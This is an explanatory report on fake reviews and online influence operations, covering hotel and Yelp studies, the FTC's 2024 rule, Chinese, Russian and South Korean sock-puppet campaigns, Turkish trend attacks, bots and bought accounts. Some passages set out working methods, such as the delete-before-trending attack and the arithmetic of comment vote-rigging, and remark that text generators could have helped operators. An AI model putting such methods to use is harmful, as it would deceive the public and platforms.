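Researchers who could not watch sellers recruit, as He and colleagues could, have looked for places where cheating would be profitable and checked whether the reviews there look different. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) did this for 2,931 American hotels, using reviews collected in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Expedia's rule made fake reviews more expensive and easier to trace.

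At the average hotel, 25% of TripAdvisor reviews gave one or two stars, against 15% on Expedia. This could just mean that TripAdvisor attracts fussier travellers. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore compared the gap between the sites across different kinds of hotel:

(TripAdvisor share − Expedia share) where somebody had a strong motive to cheat, minus the same gap where the motive was weak

If TripAdvisor users are harsher about every hotel, the subtraction cancels that out. The motive to fake reviews depends on ownership as well as competition. One company in the sample, Archon Hospitality, owned 41 hotels under various brand names. A fake review would help only one of them, but a scandal could hurt all 41, so Archon had more to lose than the owner of a single hotel.

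The results fit this reasoning. Having another hotel within half a kilometre raised the TripAdvisor gap in one- and two-star reviews by 1.9 percentage points. An independent neighbour with a small owner raised it by 4.7 points compared with having no neighbour. Independent hotels had an extra 2.4 points of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, while hotels with a large owner had 3.1 points fewer. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that, among hotels with 120 reviews, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and a hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

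The evidence on negative reviews is more convincing than the evidence on positive ones. TripAdvisor users may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia users do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews without cheating. It is much harder to explain why they would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, especially since guests rarely know who the owner is.

The method cannot identify any individual review as fake, though, and it measures only differences. If every hotel had posted ten fake reviews about itself, the subtraction would have removed all of them. The figures of six and seven are therefore a poor guide to the total amount of fraud.

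Using a site that requires a purchase as a benchmark would not work for Amazon either, as He and colleagues point out, because the paid reviewers there bought the product and were then refunded. Low cost helps explain why hotels posted fake negative reviews of their neighbours, a practice with no counterpart in the Facebook groups. A fake TripAdvisor review required no booking, and Mayzlin and colleagues note that people on Fiverr offered to write one for $5. The attacks could also bring in business, since a traveller put off one hotel might well book the one next door.

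### Using Yelp's filter as a stand-in

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used reviews filtered out by the review site Yelp as a proxy for fakes. Yelp filters out reviews that its software classifies as unreliable, which made up about 16% of the restaurant reviews in the study.

Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants, where customers already know what to expect, had fewer suspicious positive reviews than independents. Suspicious negative reviews tended to be more common when a restaurant faced more competition. The findings on independents and competition agree with those for hotels, even though the two studies used completely different methods to detect fraud.

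This design depends entirely on Yelp's filter. If the software distrusts people who have written only one review, for instance, a restaurant that attracts many first-time reviewers will look dishonest. The filter also misses convincing fakes. Luca and Zervas therefore examined a separate group of businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern. The sting provides direct evidence of intent, but only for businesses careless enough to be caught.

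Platforms also differ in what they remove. Yelp's filter was less likely to catch longer reviews, but the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than average. A proxy that works on one site may therefore mislead on another, and classifiers that judge reviews by their wording have the same problem.

The Yelp and Amazon results differ on which businesses cheat. Restaurants cheated when their reputations were weak, while the Amazon products already had above-average ratings, though their sales had been falling for weeks before the first Facebook post. Perhaps both kinds of business cheated when trade was getting worse, but the difference could also be due to earlier fake reviews that had raised the Amazon products' ratings.

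### The American rule of 2024

Buying fake reviews was already unlawful in the United States, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had no specific rule against it until 2024. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying and selling fake reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, such as offering a refund only for a five-star review. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the FTC can now go straight to federal court and seek penalties of over $53,000 per violation.

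A penalty of that size could deter sellers even if the authorities rarely imposed it. Suppose each fake review of the $25 product brings in five extra sales. The seller makes $40 on those sales, or $20.63 after paying for the review. A $53,000 penalty on one review in every 2,600 would wipe out the profit.

The rule took effect on 21 October 2024, but enforcement began slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had sent ten warning letters to companies it did not name. It had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025). The FTC accused the company of using testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it.

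In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, a Nevada company that sold supplements meant to make children taller. According to the complaint, TruHeight's own employees wrote several thousand five-star customer reviews on its website. The company also offered free or discounted products for five-star reviews on its own site and elsewhere, much as the Amazon sellers did. And it used bots with realistic user profiles to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

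The FTC has since made the order final. It imposes a $4 million judgment but suspends the rest once TruHeight and its two owners have paid $750,000, because they cannot afford the full amount. The payment also settles the claims about the supplements, so it cannot be used to calculate a price per fake review.

Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a May 2026 case against Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair firms that did not exist. According to the complaint, the owner, employees and relatives posed as customers to write five-star reviews of these firms, used pictures of real people to make the reviews believable, and bought more reviews from outsiders.

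It is less clear how well the rule can be enforced against the Facebook trade in fake reviews. He and colleagues matched about 70% of the products they studied to sellers in US trademark records. Of those matched products, 84% came from sellers in China, where an American agency will find it harder to collect a penalty.

### Machine-written reviews and fake ones

The rule contains no requirements specific to AI, but it applies to AI-generated reviews, as Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024) points out. Under the rule, a review is fake if the reviewer does not exist, never used the product or misrepresents the experience. The reviews by TruHeight's employees would be fake even if the employees had typed them by hand. As with comments to government agencies, using software to write a review is not deceptive in itself, so an honest complaint that a customer translates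 with a chatbot is a genuine review.

The FTC has been less consistent about the companies that supply the writing tools. In 2024 it settled a case against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, with an order that banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews, but it later set the order aside. Mondaq reports that the agency reconsidered after President Trump issued an executive order on AI, and decided that its original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the ban unduly burdened innovation. A business that uses such a tool to write reviews from invented customers still breaks the rule.

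None of these cases measures how common machine-written reviews are, and even an exact count of them would not give the number of fakes. Suppose a site has 100 fake reviews, 20 of them written by a language model, and 900 genuine ones, 45 of them written with a model's help. Only 20 of the 65 machine-written reviews, or 31%, are fake. Anyone who treated all 65 as fraud would accuse 45 honest customers and miss the other 80 fakes.

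A rise in the number of machine-written reviews could mean that fraud had grown, that more honest customers were using chatbots, or that the paid reviewers in the Facebook groups had stopped typing their own five-star reviews. A more informative test would compare products whose sellers are known to recruit reviewers with similar products whose sellers are not. Honest customers probably use chatbots about equally for both, so a higher share of machine-written reviews in the first group would point to fraud.

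## How did governments and parties run sock puppets by hand?

Governments could have people already on their payroll post from many accounts all day, whereas Amazon sellers had to find customers with real accounts and pay for an order with every fake review. Leaks and criminal cases have exposed such government operations in China, Russia and South Korea. A second South Korean case involved a politically connected blogger whose software voted on other people's comments.

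### 43,757 posts from one Chinese district

People in China call the government's undercover commenters the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan, about eight US cents, per post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. Workers had emailed copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for them. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from the emails for their 2017 paper, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*.

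King and colleagues found no sign in the emails of the rumoured fee per post. More than 200 government bodies, including the tax bureau and the district court, contributed 99.3% of the posts. Nearly all the commenters were government employees, who probably posted as part of their ordinary jobs. King and colleagues also looked for bots but concluded that people had written the posts.

The workload was light, at about three posts a week for each government body. The archive contains 30,215 posts from the year beginning in February 2013, or roughly 150 per body.

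### From one district to 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimated the national total in four steps:

1. They searched Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, for accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded the district government's posts. They found 1,031, and the leaked emails covered 202 of them. If the other accounts' owners behaved in the same way, the district produced 30,215 × 1,031 / 202 ≈ 154,000 posts that year.
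2. They assumed that 62% of the district's residents were online, the national rate for urban areas. That makes about 290,000 internet users and 0.53 posts per user.
3. They applied this rate to the whole of Jiangxi, which gave 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided the Jiangxi total by the province's internet users and multiplied the result by China's 618 million users, which gave 448 million posts in 2013.

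The last two steps are inconsistent. Step 3 implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but step 4 divides by 14.68 million, which raises the rate from 0.53 posts per user to 0.73. If both steps used the same number, it would cancel out, and the national estimate would be

0.531 × 617.6 million ≈ 328 million

The first step is a larger source of uncertainty. It multiplies the known posts by five, based on a count of Weibo accounts with few followers, but such accounts produced only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts, or 1.6%. The estimate also depends on the year chosen, because more than 18,000 of the 30,215 posts appeared around a single festival in April 2013. Over the rest of the archive, from February to November 2014, the pace fell to about 17,000 posts a year. The calculation also assumes that one district with an unusually rich revolutionary history is typical of the country.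 King and colleagues give no margin of error, but they state their assumptions so that others can change them. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of millions better than it supports any particular figure.

Even 448 million fabricated posts would have been few compared with the roughly 80 billion posts that people in China wrote each year on commercial social media. King and colleagues estimated that one in 178 of those commercial posts was fabricated, but they seem to have counted all 448 million fakes, more than half of which, by their own estimate, went to government websites. The 212 million on commercial sites amount to about one post in 380.

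The researchers tested whether they had identified the right accounts by posing as ordinary users and privately messaging a sample of suspected commenters across China. They praised a comment and asked whether its author had any experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the commenters known from the leaked emails and only 19% of a comparison group unlikely to include many such commenters.

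The close match between the first two figures supports the method, but only 6.5% of people replied. The researchers also withheld the sample size to protect the respondents, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error. If the true figure for the suspected accounts were 50% instead of 59%, about 18% of those accounts would not belong to government commenters.

### Praise instead of argument

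Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had mostly assumed that government commenters argued with critics. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, and 65% of those posts argued or taunted foreign countries. Among 200 randomly chosen posts from the leaked emails, none did. If even 5% of the leaked posts had been of this kind, the chance of finding none in 200 would have been

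0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 28,000

About 80% of the leaked posts were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. A typical one reads "I love China". Another 14% praised officials or policies, or made suggestions, without disputing anyone's view.

Because workers might have reported only their safest posts to the office, the researchers downloaded 167,977 posts from 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails and estimated that 6% were arguments. About 8% of posts from suspected accounts in 100 other counties were arguments or taunts.

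The posts also came in bursts, often around unrest or politically sensitive dates. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the propaganda office circulated an email about the incident at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was telling the city government about hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to distract people from events that might lead to protests, and that it saw little point in rebutting ordinary criticism.

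There is stronger evidence for what officials posted than for why they posted it. Officials who post as an extra duty may choose slogans because they are quick to write and cannot offend a superior. More than half of the posts with a known location were on government websites, which seems an odd place to distract a potential crowd. King and colleagues accept that some of the activity may be routine propaganda, but argue that its timing points to distraction. Either way, internet users who took arguing as the sign of a government poster were mostly accusing the wrong people.

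### Shifts and quotas in St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in St Petersburg, employed full-time writers. Files that hackers leaked in 2014 showed about 500 employees and a budget of about $1 million a month, according to Meduza (2018). Global Voices (2015) reported a staff of over 400, based on different documents and an interview with a former employee.

Lyudmila Savchuk, a journalist, worked there undercover for two months in early 2015. In an account published by the Danish research institute DIIS, she describes a day shift from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. and a night shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., with a few hundred people always at work. The agency fired Savchuk, who then sued it for breaking labour law and won symbolic damages, according to The Week's *Russia's troll army*.

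Former employees give broadly similar figures for output. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a woman who answered a job advertisement in 2013 found that each team member had to write about 100 comments a day. In The Independent's *Revealed*, the blogger Marat Burkhard said workers had to write at least 135 comments in a 12-hour shift, or about 11 an hour, or be fired. Another former employee told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL about posting up to 120 comments in 11 hours, which is nearly the same pace.

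A worker quoted by Davies (2017) gave the highest figure, saying "we" wrote about 200 comments and 20 news posts a day. It is unclear whether this was each person's output or a team's.

The pay was good for a job with few requirements. One recruit told Time it was 45,000 rubles a month, then about $700, well above starting salaries in the recruit's field.

Supervisors favoured tasks they could check easily. Burkhard told RFE/RL that supervisors gave each team of three people five keywords to place throughout their comments. He described about 40 rooms with 20 people in each, and said staff could be fired for laughing. That would make 800 workers, more than the leaked documents show, so he may have overestimated or counted desks shared between shifts.

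### Pretending to be American

Most of those accounts concern comments in Russian. The agency's American department had a harder job, because its staff had to pass as Americans in a foreign language. The best description of their work is in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. An indictment contains allegations rather than a court's findings, but this one quotes internal documents and fits what former employees had described. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019), senators from both parties also identified the Kremlin-backed agency as the leader of Russia's social media effort in 2016.

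By July 2016 more than 80 employees worked in the department, sometimes called the "translator project". They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and had lists of US holidays so their personas could post about them. Technical staff rented servers in the United States to hide the posts' Russian origin. Some employees used real Americans' dates of birth and social security numbers to open PayPal accounts.

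Managers checked whether posts looked as if Americans had written them, and gave feedback on quality. They also checked whether posts followed the political line. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised the person running "Secured Borders", an anti-immigration Facebook group, for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton.

A second case, against the project's chief accountant, includes more of these instructions. *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes how staff summarised American news stories in August 2017 and wrote a suggested response to each. Another instruction was not to use headlines from the right-wing site Breitbart in liberal groups, or from the Washington Post in conservative ones.

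A persona needed far fewer posts than the Russian comment quotas demanded:

- "Rachell Edison", a supposed gun-rights supporter on Facebook, posted over 700 times between December 2016 and May 2017, or about four times a day.
- "Luisa Haynes" wrote over 2,000 tweets in about a year, or five or six a day, and gained more than 55,000 followers.
- The Twitter account @CovfefeNationUS posted or reposted over 23,000 messages in November and December 2017, or more than 370 a day.

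These figures are per account, and one employee could run several accounts, so they do not show output per worker. They do suggest that writing as a believable person was much slower than reposting other people's messages. Follower counts do not measure the accounts' effect on voters.

The English was often awkward. Staff used a stolen American identity to email political groups in Florida, writing that "the elections winner will be predestined by purple states". Many local groups still agreed to join the pro-Trump rallies that the Russians were organising. Poor English made exposure more likely, but people who already agreed with the message could overlook it.

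Staff also made mistakes unrelated to language. In May 2016 they persuaded a real American to stand outside the White House with a sign reading "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss". Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who funded the agency, turned 55 three days later. In September 2017 an employee told a relative by email that the FBI had "busted our activity" and boasted that Americans had believed the posts came from "their people".

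### What the Russian budget paid for

The indictment puts the monthly budget in September 2016 at over 73 million rubles, or $1.25 million. That budget covered all of Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russia itself, the European Union and Ukraine, so it is not the cost of interfering in the American election alone. Holt reports that the project spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Neither document gives a total for the United States.

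A rough calculation suggests that American posts were a small part of the bill. Alan Baskayev, a former employee who described the agency's work on American users, earned 50,000 rubles a month, according to The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'*. If 80 people earned that much, their wages would have been

80 × 50,000 = 4 million rubles a month

or about 5.5% of the budget. Staff with good English may have earned more, but doubling their pay would raise the share only to 11%. Advertising was a smaller item still. From January to June 2018 the project's proposed budget exceeded $10 million, of which advertising on Facebook and Instagram, together with payments for bloggers and accounts on Twitter, came to about $84,000.

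### South Korean agents in internet cafes

On 11 December 2012, shortly before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition politician tracked down an agent of the National Intelligence Service at an office away from its headquarters. The agent stayed locked inside for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files. Prosecutors still found emails listing Twitter accounts, their passwords and the agents responsible for them. The accounts had supported Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate who won the election.

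The court records list 716 accounts, some of which had used more than one name. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) compared the list with a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012. The list is probably incomplete, because the judge refused to admit tweets from another 400 accounts that prosecutors suspected.

Agents met every day to receive their tasks, then went to internet cafes to hide their IP addresses. They reported how many tweets they had sent, how many followers they had gained and how many right-wing commentators' tweets they had shared. They also gave their passwords to a chief officer, who could inspect the accounts.

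Keller and colleagues explain the results with principal-agent theory, which deals with employers who cannot fully observe their employees' work. A manager can count tweets in seconds but needs much longer to judge whether 20 accounts look like 20 different people. An agent who only has to meet a target therefore has little reason to invent 20 personalities.

The tweets fit this explanation. The sample contains about 195,000 tweets from 702 of the accounts, and 48% were retweets. Only a little over half of the remaining 100,000 had distinct wording, so at most about a quarter of all the tweets needed new text. The true share was probably lower, because a 10% sample misses many duplicates and some accounts mainly posted newspaper headlines. *How to Manipulate Social Media* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2017), an earlier analysis, describes one group of accounts that mostly retweeted and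 another that mostly posted links to news articles.

Copying let agents post a very large number of tweets. Scaling up the sample gives an estimate of almost two million over the whole period, nearly all sent before the agent was discovered. The court records link accounts to at least 20 agents. If only 20 people ran all the accounts, each sent roughly 700 tweets per working day, five times the Russian quota of 135 comments, though a larger team would lower this figure. Agents used TweetDeck, a program that can control several Twitter accounts at once, so identical tweets often appeared in the same second.

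The agents also tweeted mainly in office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users were most active. After the discovery on 11 December, the accounts fell almost silent while other users were tweeting more about the election. These shared habits later helped researchers find hundreds of other suspected accounts. The supervisors' targets were also misleading, since about 40% of the retweets the known accounts received came from other accounts in the campaign.

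### Druking's votes on Naver

A few years later, another South Korean operation mostly voted on comments instead of writing them. Many South Koreans read the news on Naver, a web portal that displays articles with readers' comments underneath. Readers could vote comments up or down, and the most popular appeared first. Kim Dong-won, a blogger who used the name Druking, ran a group whose software, KingCrab, logged in to many accounts and voted automatically. According to a special prosecutor, the group cast tens of millions of votes on more than a million comments.

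An operator who votes on existing comments doesn't have to write anything. Real readers have already written something on every side of a popular story, so the operator only has to pick a suitable comment. Suppose a site ranks comments by upvotes minus downvotes, and the leading comment has a score of 900 while the operator's favourite has 500. If 600 controlled accounts upvote the favourite, its score rises to 1,100 and it takes first place. If the same accounts also downvote the former leader, its score drops to 300 and it may disappear from the first page.

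Analysing the text, as Kao did with the net neutrality comments, would not reveal the fraud, because the favoured comment may be completely sincere. The operator fakes the number of people who appear to agree with it. This requires enough accounts to outvote real readers, and software that can use those accounts without Naver noticing.

The proof came from a police investigation, a special prosecutor and several trials. South Korea's ruling Democratic Party had asked the police to investigate suspicious comments critical of the government, and the suspects turned out to include its own members. Druking had worked to help the party's candidate, Moon Jae-in, who became president in 2017. In July 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence for Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor and close ally of Moon, for conspiring in the scheme. Kim denied the charge. The offence was obstructing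 Naver's business by feeding false votes into its system, so prosecutors did not have to show that any comment was false.

### Where writing was the bottleneck

The output figures below are rough and measure different things, since a vote or a retweet takes far less effort than an original post.

| Operation | Output | Language skill | Supervision | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong officials | About three reported posts a week per government body | Native, mostly slogans | Copies of posts sent to the office | Kept records that leaked |
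| Russian comment writers | 100 to 135 comments a shift | Native | Quotas and keywords | Gave former staff reasons to talk |
| Russians posing as Americans | Often a few posts a day per persona | Foreign, sometimes awkward | Content reviews and written instructions | Odd English and careless emails |
| South Korean agents | Perhaps 700 tweets a day each, mostly copied | Native | Counts of tweets and followers | Identical tweets in office hours |
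| Druking's group | Tens of millions of votes | None needed for voting | Software did the voting | Provoked its own party into going to the police |

The time it took to write comments limited output most clearly among the Russian comment writers. They were fluent and worked long shifts, but they still had to type a new comment about every five minutes. If a worker had approved one machine-written comment a minute, a 12-hour shift would have produced 720 comments instead of 135. The agency would then have needed more accounts, or the existing ones would have posted at a suspicious rate.

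Writers with the skill to run the American personas were scarce. Four posts a day took little typing, but the writer had to know American slang, holidays and political quarrels well enough to avoid suspicion. A tool that generated fluent text would have saved little of the total budget, but it could have removed awkward phrases and let employees with weak English run convincing accounts.

The South Korean agents had the language skills to vary their tweets but hardly used them, because their targets gave them no reason to make the effort. Software that rewrote each message would have removed the identical wording with almost no effort from the agents, but it would not have stopped them from tweeting during office hours or shutting down together.

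Officials in Zhanggong needed only slogans and wrote just a few posts a week. A text generator could have saved them some time, but how much they posted depended mainly on when the propaganda office wanted a burst of posts. It could have helped Druking's group even less, because Naver's readers wrote the comments the group used.

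## What did bots and bought accounts do, and what did they cost?

Druking's software moved existing comments up a ranking without writing any, and simple bots on most platforms also promoted content rather than writing it. A script can make many accounts follow a politician, like a video, repost a link or cast a vote within seconds. Platforms use counts of these actions to decide what to show people, so an operator who fakes the counts can get the platform to spread the message.

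### Nonsense tweets on the trending list

Twitter's trending list showed users the most popular keywords and hashtags of the moment, and in Turkey agencies sold places on it. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, worked out the method, partly by registering a decoy account with a free-follower scheme that stole users' passwords. The decoy posted 563 tweets in six months. An attack had five steps:

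1. A client chose a keyword, such as a slogan or the name of a betting site.
2. The attacker had hundreds of accounts tweet the keyword once each within a few minutes, alongside random dictionary words. One of these tweets translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".
3. The accounts deleted the tweets, usually within ten minutes.
4. Twitter updated the list every five minutes from recent tweets without checking whether they still existed, so the keyword appeared on it.
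5. Users who clicked on the keyword found no tweets, which let the client post the first one.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), a follow-up study, adds that the accounts usually posted within a single minute and took part in many attacks.

In 71% of the attacks that Elmas and colleagues could time, the attackers had deleted every tweet before the keyword reached the trending list. Deletion also hid the attacks from the owners of hijacked accounts. Of 1,031 accounts the researchers examined, 486 had recent, well-written tweets and conversations with other users. Some of these openly backed the opposition but had also posted and deleted slogans praising President Erdoğan. The researchers suspect that attackers had hijacked most of the 486. They contacted 13 owners, who either had not known about the hijacking or did not think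 it was serious enough to deal with.

The attacks took up a large share of the most visible places. These are daily averages for 18 June to 1 September 2019:

| Trending list | Attacked trends in the top 5 | Attacked trends in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| World | 13.7% | 19.7% |

The share of Turkey's top five Twitter trends that were attacked peaked at 68.4% on 19 June 2019, four days before Istanbul reran its mayoral election. Across the Turkish top 50 from June 2015 to September 2019, Elmas and colleagues found attacks on only 6.6% of trends. This figure is lower partly because attackers gained little from the lower positions, and partly because the researchers could search only 1% of all tweets and so missed some attacks. About 95% of the attacks they detected succeeded, but the true success rate was probably lower, because small attacks were more likely to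 fail and harder to detect in the sample.

Most clients were not political. Of the 6,566 keywords that attackers pushed in 2019, 2,131 were advertisements, mainly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, such as a demand for jobs for food engineers, and 802 were about politics. One network of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the ruling party and 80 for its main rival, which suggests its operators worked for anyone who paid.

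Fake trends could draw in real users and mislead researchers. On 3 September 2018 attackers pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto the trending list. Many real users then argued about it, and several academic studies later treated it as a spontaneous public outburst. Anyone who collected the tweets afterwards would have missed the ones that started the trend, because the attackers had deleted them.

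Elmas and colleagues cite a 2020 BBC report that a fake trend in Saudi Arabia cost about £150, and a 2013 report that Twitter charged $200,000 for a one-day promoted trend. The countries and years differ, but the price gap is large enough to explain why advertisers were tempted to buy fake trends.

A language model would have added little to these attacks, because the text only had to get past a spam filter and was not meant for readers. Sensible tweets could have stayed online without looking suspicious to the public, but the owners of the hijacked accounts would have noticed them. Twitter could have stopped the attacks by ignoring deleted tweets when it calculated trends. The researchers reported the problem in July 2019 and again in June 2020, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

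### Did bots help falsehoods spread?

It is harder to measure whether bots help a false story spread from person to person than whether they get a slogan onto a list. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) studied articles from unreliable sources on Twitter around the 2016 American presidential election. Accounts that actively spread these articles were significantly more likely to be bots. The bots were especially active in the first moments, before an article went viral, and they aimed replies and mentions at users with many followers. Real people then retweeted the bots' posts.

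*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tracked stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had rated true or false, and found that the false ones travelled further and faster. Bots sped up both kinds about equally, and the false stories kept their lead when the researchers removed the bots from the data. The researchers concluded that human behaviour explained the difference.

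Both findings can be right, because bots can help a false story spread without explaining why it reaches more people than a true one. Suppose that without bots a true story would reach 1,000 people and a false one 3,000, and that bots add 20% to each. The totals become 1,200 and 3,600. The false story still reaches three times as many people, so bots do not explain its lead. But it reaches 600 more people than it would have without them, which helps an operator who wants to spread it. The studies also classified material differently, with Shao and colleagues using the reliability of an article's source and Vosoughi, Roy and Aral using verdicts on individual stories.

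Bots' early posting does not prove that they made articles go viral. A bot that automatically reposts everything from one website will be early to share the articles that fail as well as those that spread. Shao and colleagues found that bots heavily supported the successful unreliable sources, but the bots' operators may have chosen sources that were already popular.

Both teams identified bots with versions of Botometer, an Indiana University program that estimates how bot-like an account is from its profile and behaviour. If the program mistook very active partisans for bots, the first study attributed human activity to bots. The second study removed the accounts identified as bots, but any well-disguised bots that the program missed would have stayed in the data, and their activity may have been attributed to humans. Hijacked accounts are a particular problem because, as Elmas and colleagues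 point out, Botometer examines a snapshot of an account, so it could not have detected the Turkish accounts from tweets that had already been deleted.

### Eleven cents per task

Operators who did not want to risk detection by using software could pay people to click and post instead. Crowdturfing means hiring many online workers to post fake reviews, comments or likes for small payments. *Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied Zhubajie and Sandaha, two Chinese websites that ran this trade in public. A customer described a task and set a price, workers sent links or screenshots as proof, and the customer approved or rejected the work. The sites kept 20% of the money.

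Customers had spent about $3.2 million on the two sites by September 2011, based on the totals Wang and colleagues list for each. Most workers earned about 11 cents per accepted task, and nearly 70% earned less than a dollar in total. The top 5% of workers received about 80% of the money. On Weibo, the top 1% of workers each controlled at least 100 accounts.

Human workers can solve the puzzles that stop bots, and they post during waking hours. Only about 2% of the Weibo accounts these workers used were inaccessible by the time of the study, presumably because Weibo had banned them.

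The researchers also became customers themselves, and paid workers to advertise real shops on Weibo, in chat groups and on forums:

- **An iPhone dealer.** The campaigns cost $45 and brought 491 clicks, or 9 cents per click.
- **A holiday in the Maldives.** The campaigns cost $45 and brought 218 clicks, or 21 cents per click.

An ordinary display advertisement cost about 1 cent per click at the time. The Weibo posts about the Maldives could have appeared in up to 220,000 timelines, but they produced only 28 clicks, about one for every 7,900 timelines.

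Wang and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of spam highly effective. Their best evidence is that the travel site sold 11 Maldives trips on the day the campaign began, compared with four in the month before. But two customers bought all 11, so the increase could easily have been a coincidence.

Another of their tests showed that a campaign could run short of workers even when it had money to pay for more posts. On China's largest crowdturfing site, the researchers requested 300 Weibo posts advertising an amusement park and let each worker account submit only one. They received 204, and the number of IP addresses suggests that some people had used several worker accounts.

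### Four cents for a Twitter account

Some sellers specialised in accounts. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, which is consistent with the total cost of more than $5,000 that Krebs on Security (2013) reports for the project. The sellers filled 90% of orders within three days.

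Each barrier to registration raised the price a little. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. Facebook accounts cost about $0.10 each, or between $0.45 and $1.50 if the seller had verified them by phone, although the researchers could not buy any to check that they worked. CAPTCHAs blocked 92% of the sellers' attempts when Twitter required one, but the sellers had thousands of internet addresses and kept trying.

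Sellers typically kept accounts for a month before selling them, and some advertised the accounts' age as an advantage, because Twitter needed stronger evidence to suspend older accounts. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive.

Twitter and the researchers then tried to disrupt the market. They used patterns in how the sellers had named and registered their accounts to identify several million more, and suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' stock. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended. Of those they bought two weeks later, 54% were.

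The asking prices hardly changed, but the price of a working account did. If a seller charges 4 cents and does not replace dead accounts, the buyer really pays

$0.04 / 0.10 = $0.40 just after the purge

$0.04 / 0.46 = $0.09 two weeks later

The purge made a working account about ten times as expensive, but most of the increase disappeared within two weeks. Thomas and colleagues recommended catching fake accounts at registration, because sellers could restock too quickly for a single purge to do them much damage.

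### Likes and comments by the basket

Buyers could also pay for comments, likes, views and followers directly instead of buying accounts. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence have bought fake engagement since 2019 to test how well platforms remove it. In the first test, they spent €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the fake engagement was still online. They also reported a sample of the accounts used to deliver it, and more than 95% of those were still active after three weeks.

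*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers bought engagement for 126 non-political posts and traced it to 30,011 fake accounts. The table shows how much of the purchased engagement remained after four weeks in some of the annual tests.

| Platform | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
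|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 92% | 99.9% | 99% | 84% |
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
| TikTok | 99.7% | 97% | 99.9% | 68% or 83% |
| YouTube | 97% | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 74% | 82% | 62% | 43% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok in 2025. By either figure, removal improved on every platform in the table between 2024 and 2025. Most of the platforms had removed almost nothing for years before that. The tests are small and depend on the sellers chosen, so a change of a few points means little, but the drops on X and YouTube are too large to dismiss.

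The platforms also removed an average of 50.4% of the identified accounts within five weeks, up from 13% in 2024. That average gives equal weight to seven platforms, whose removal rates ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, a Russian network.

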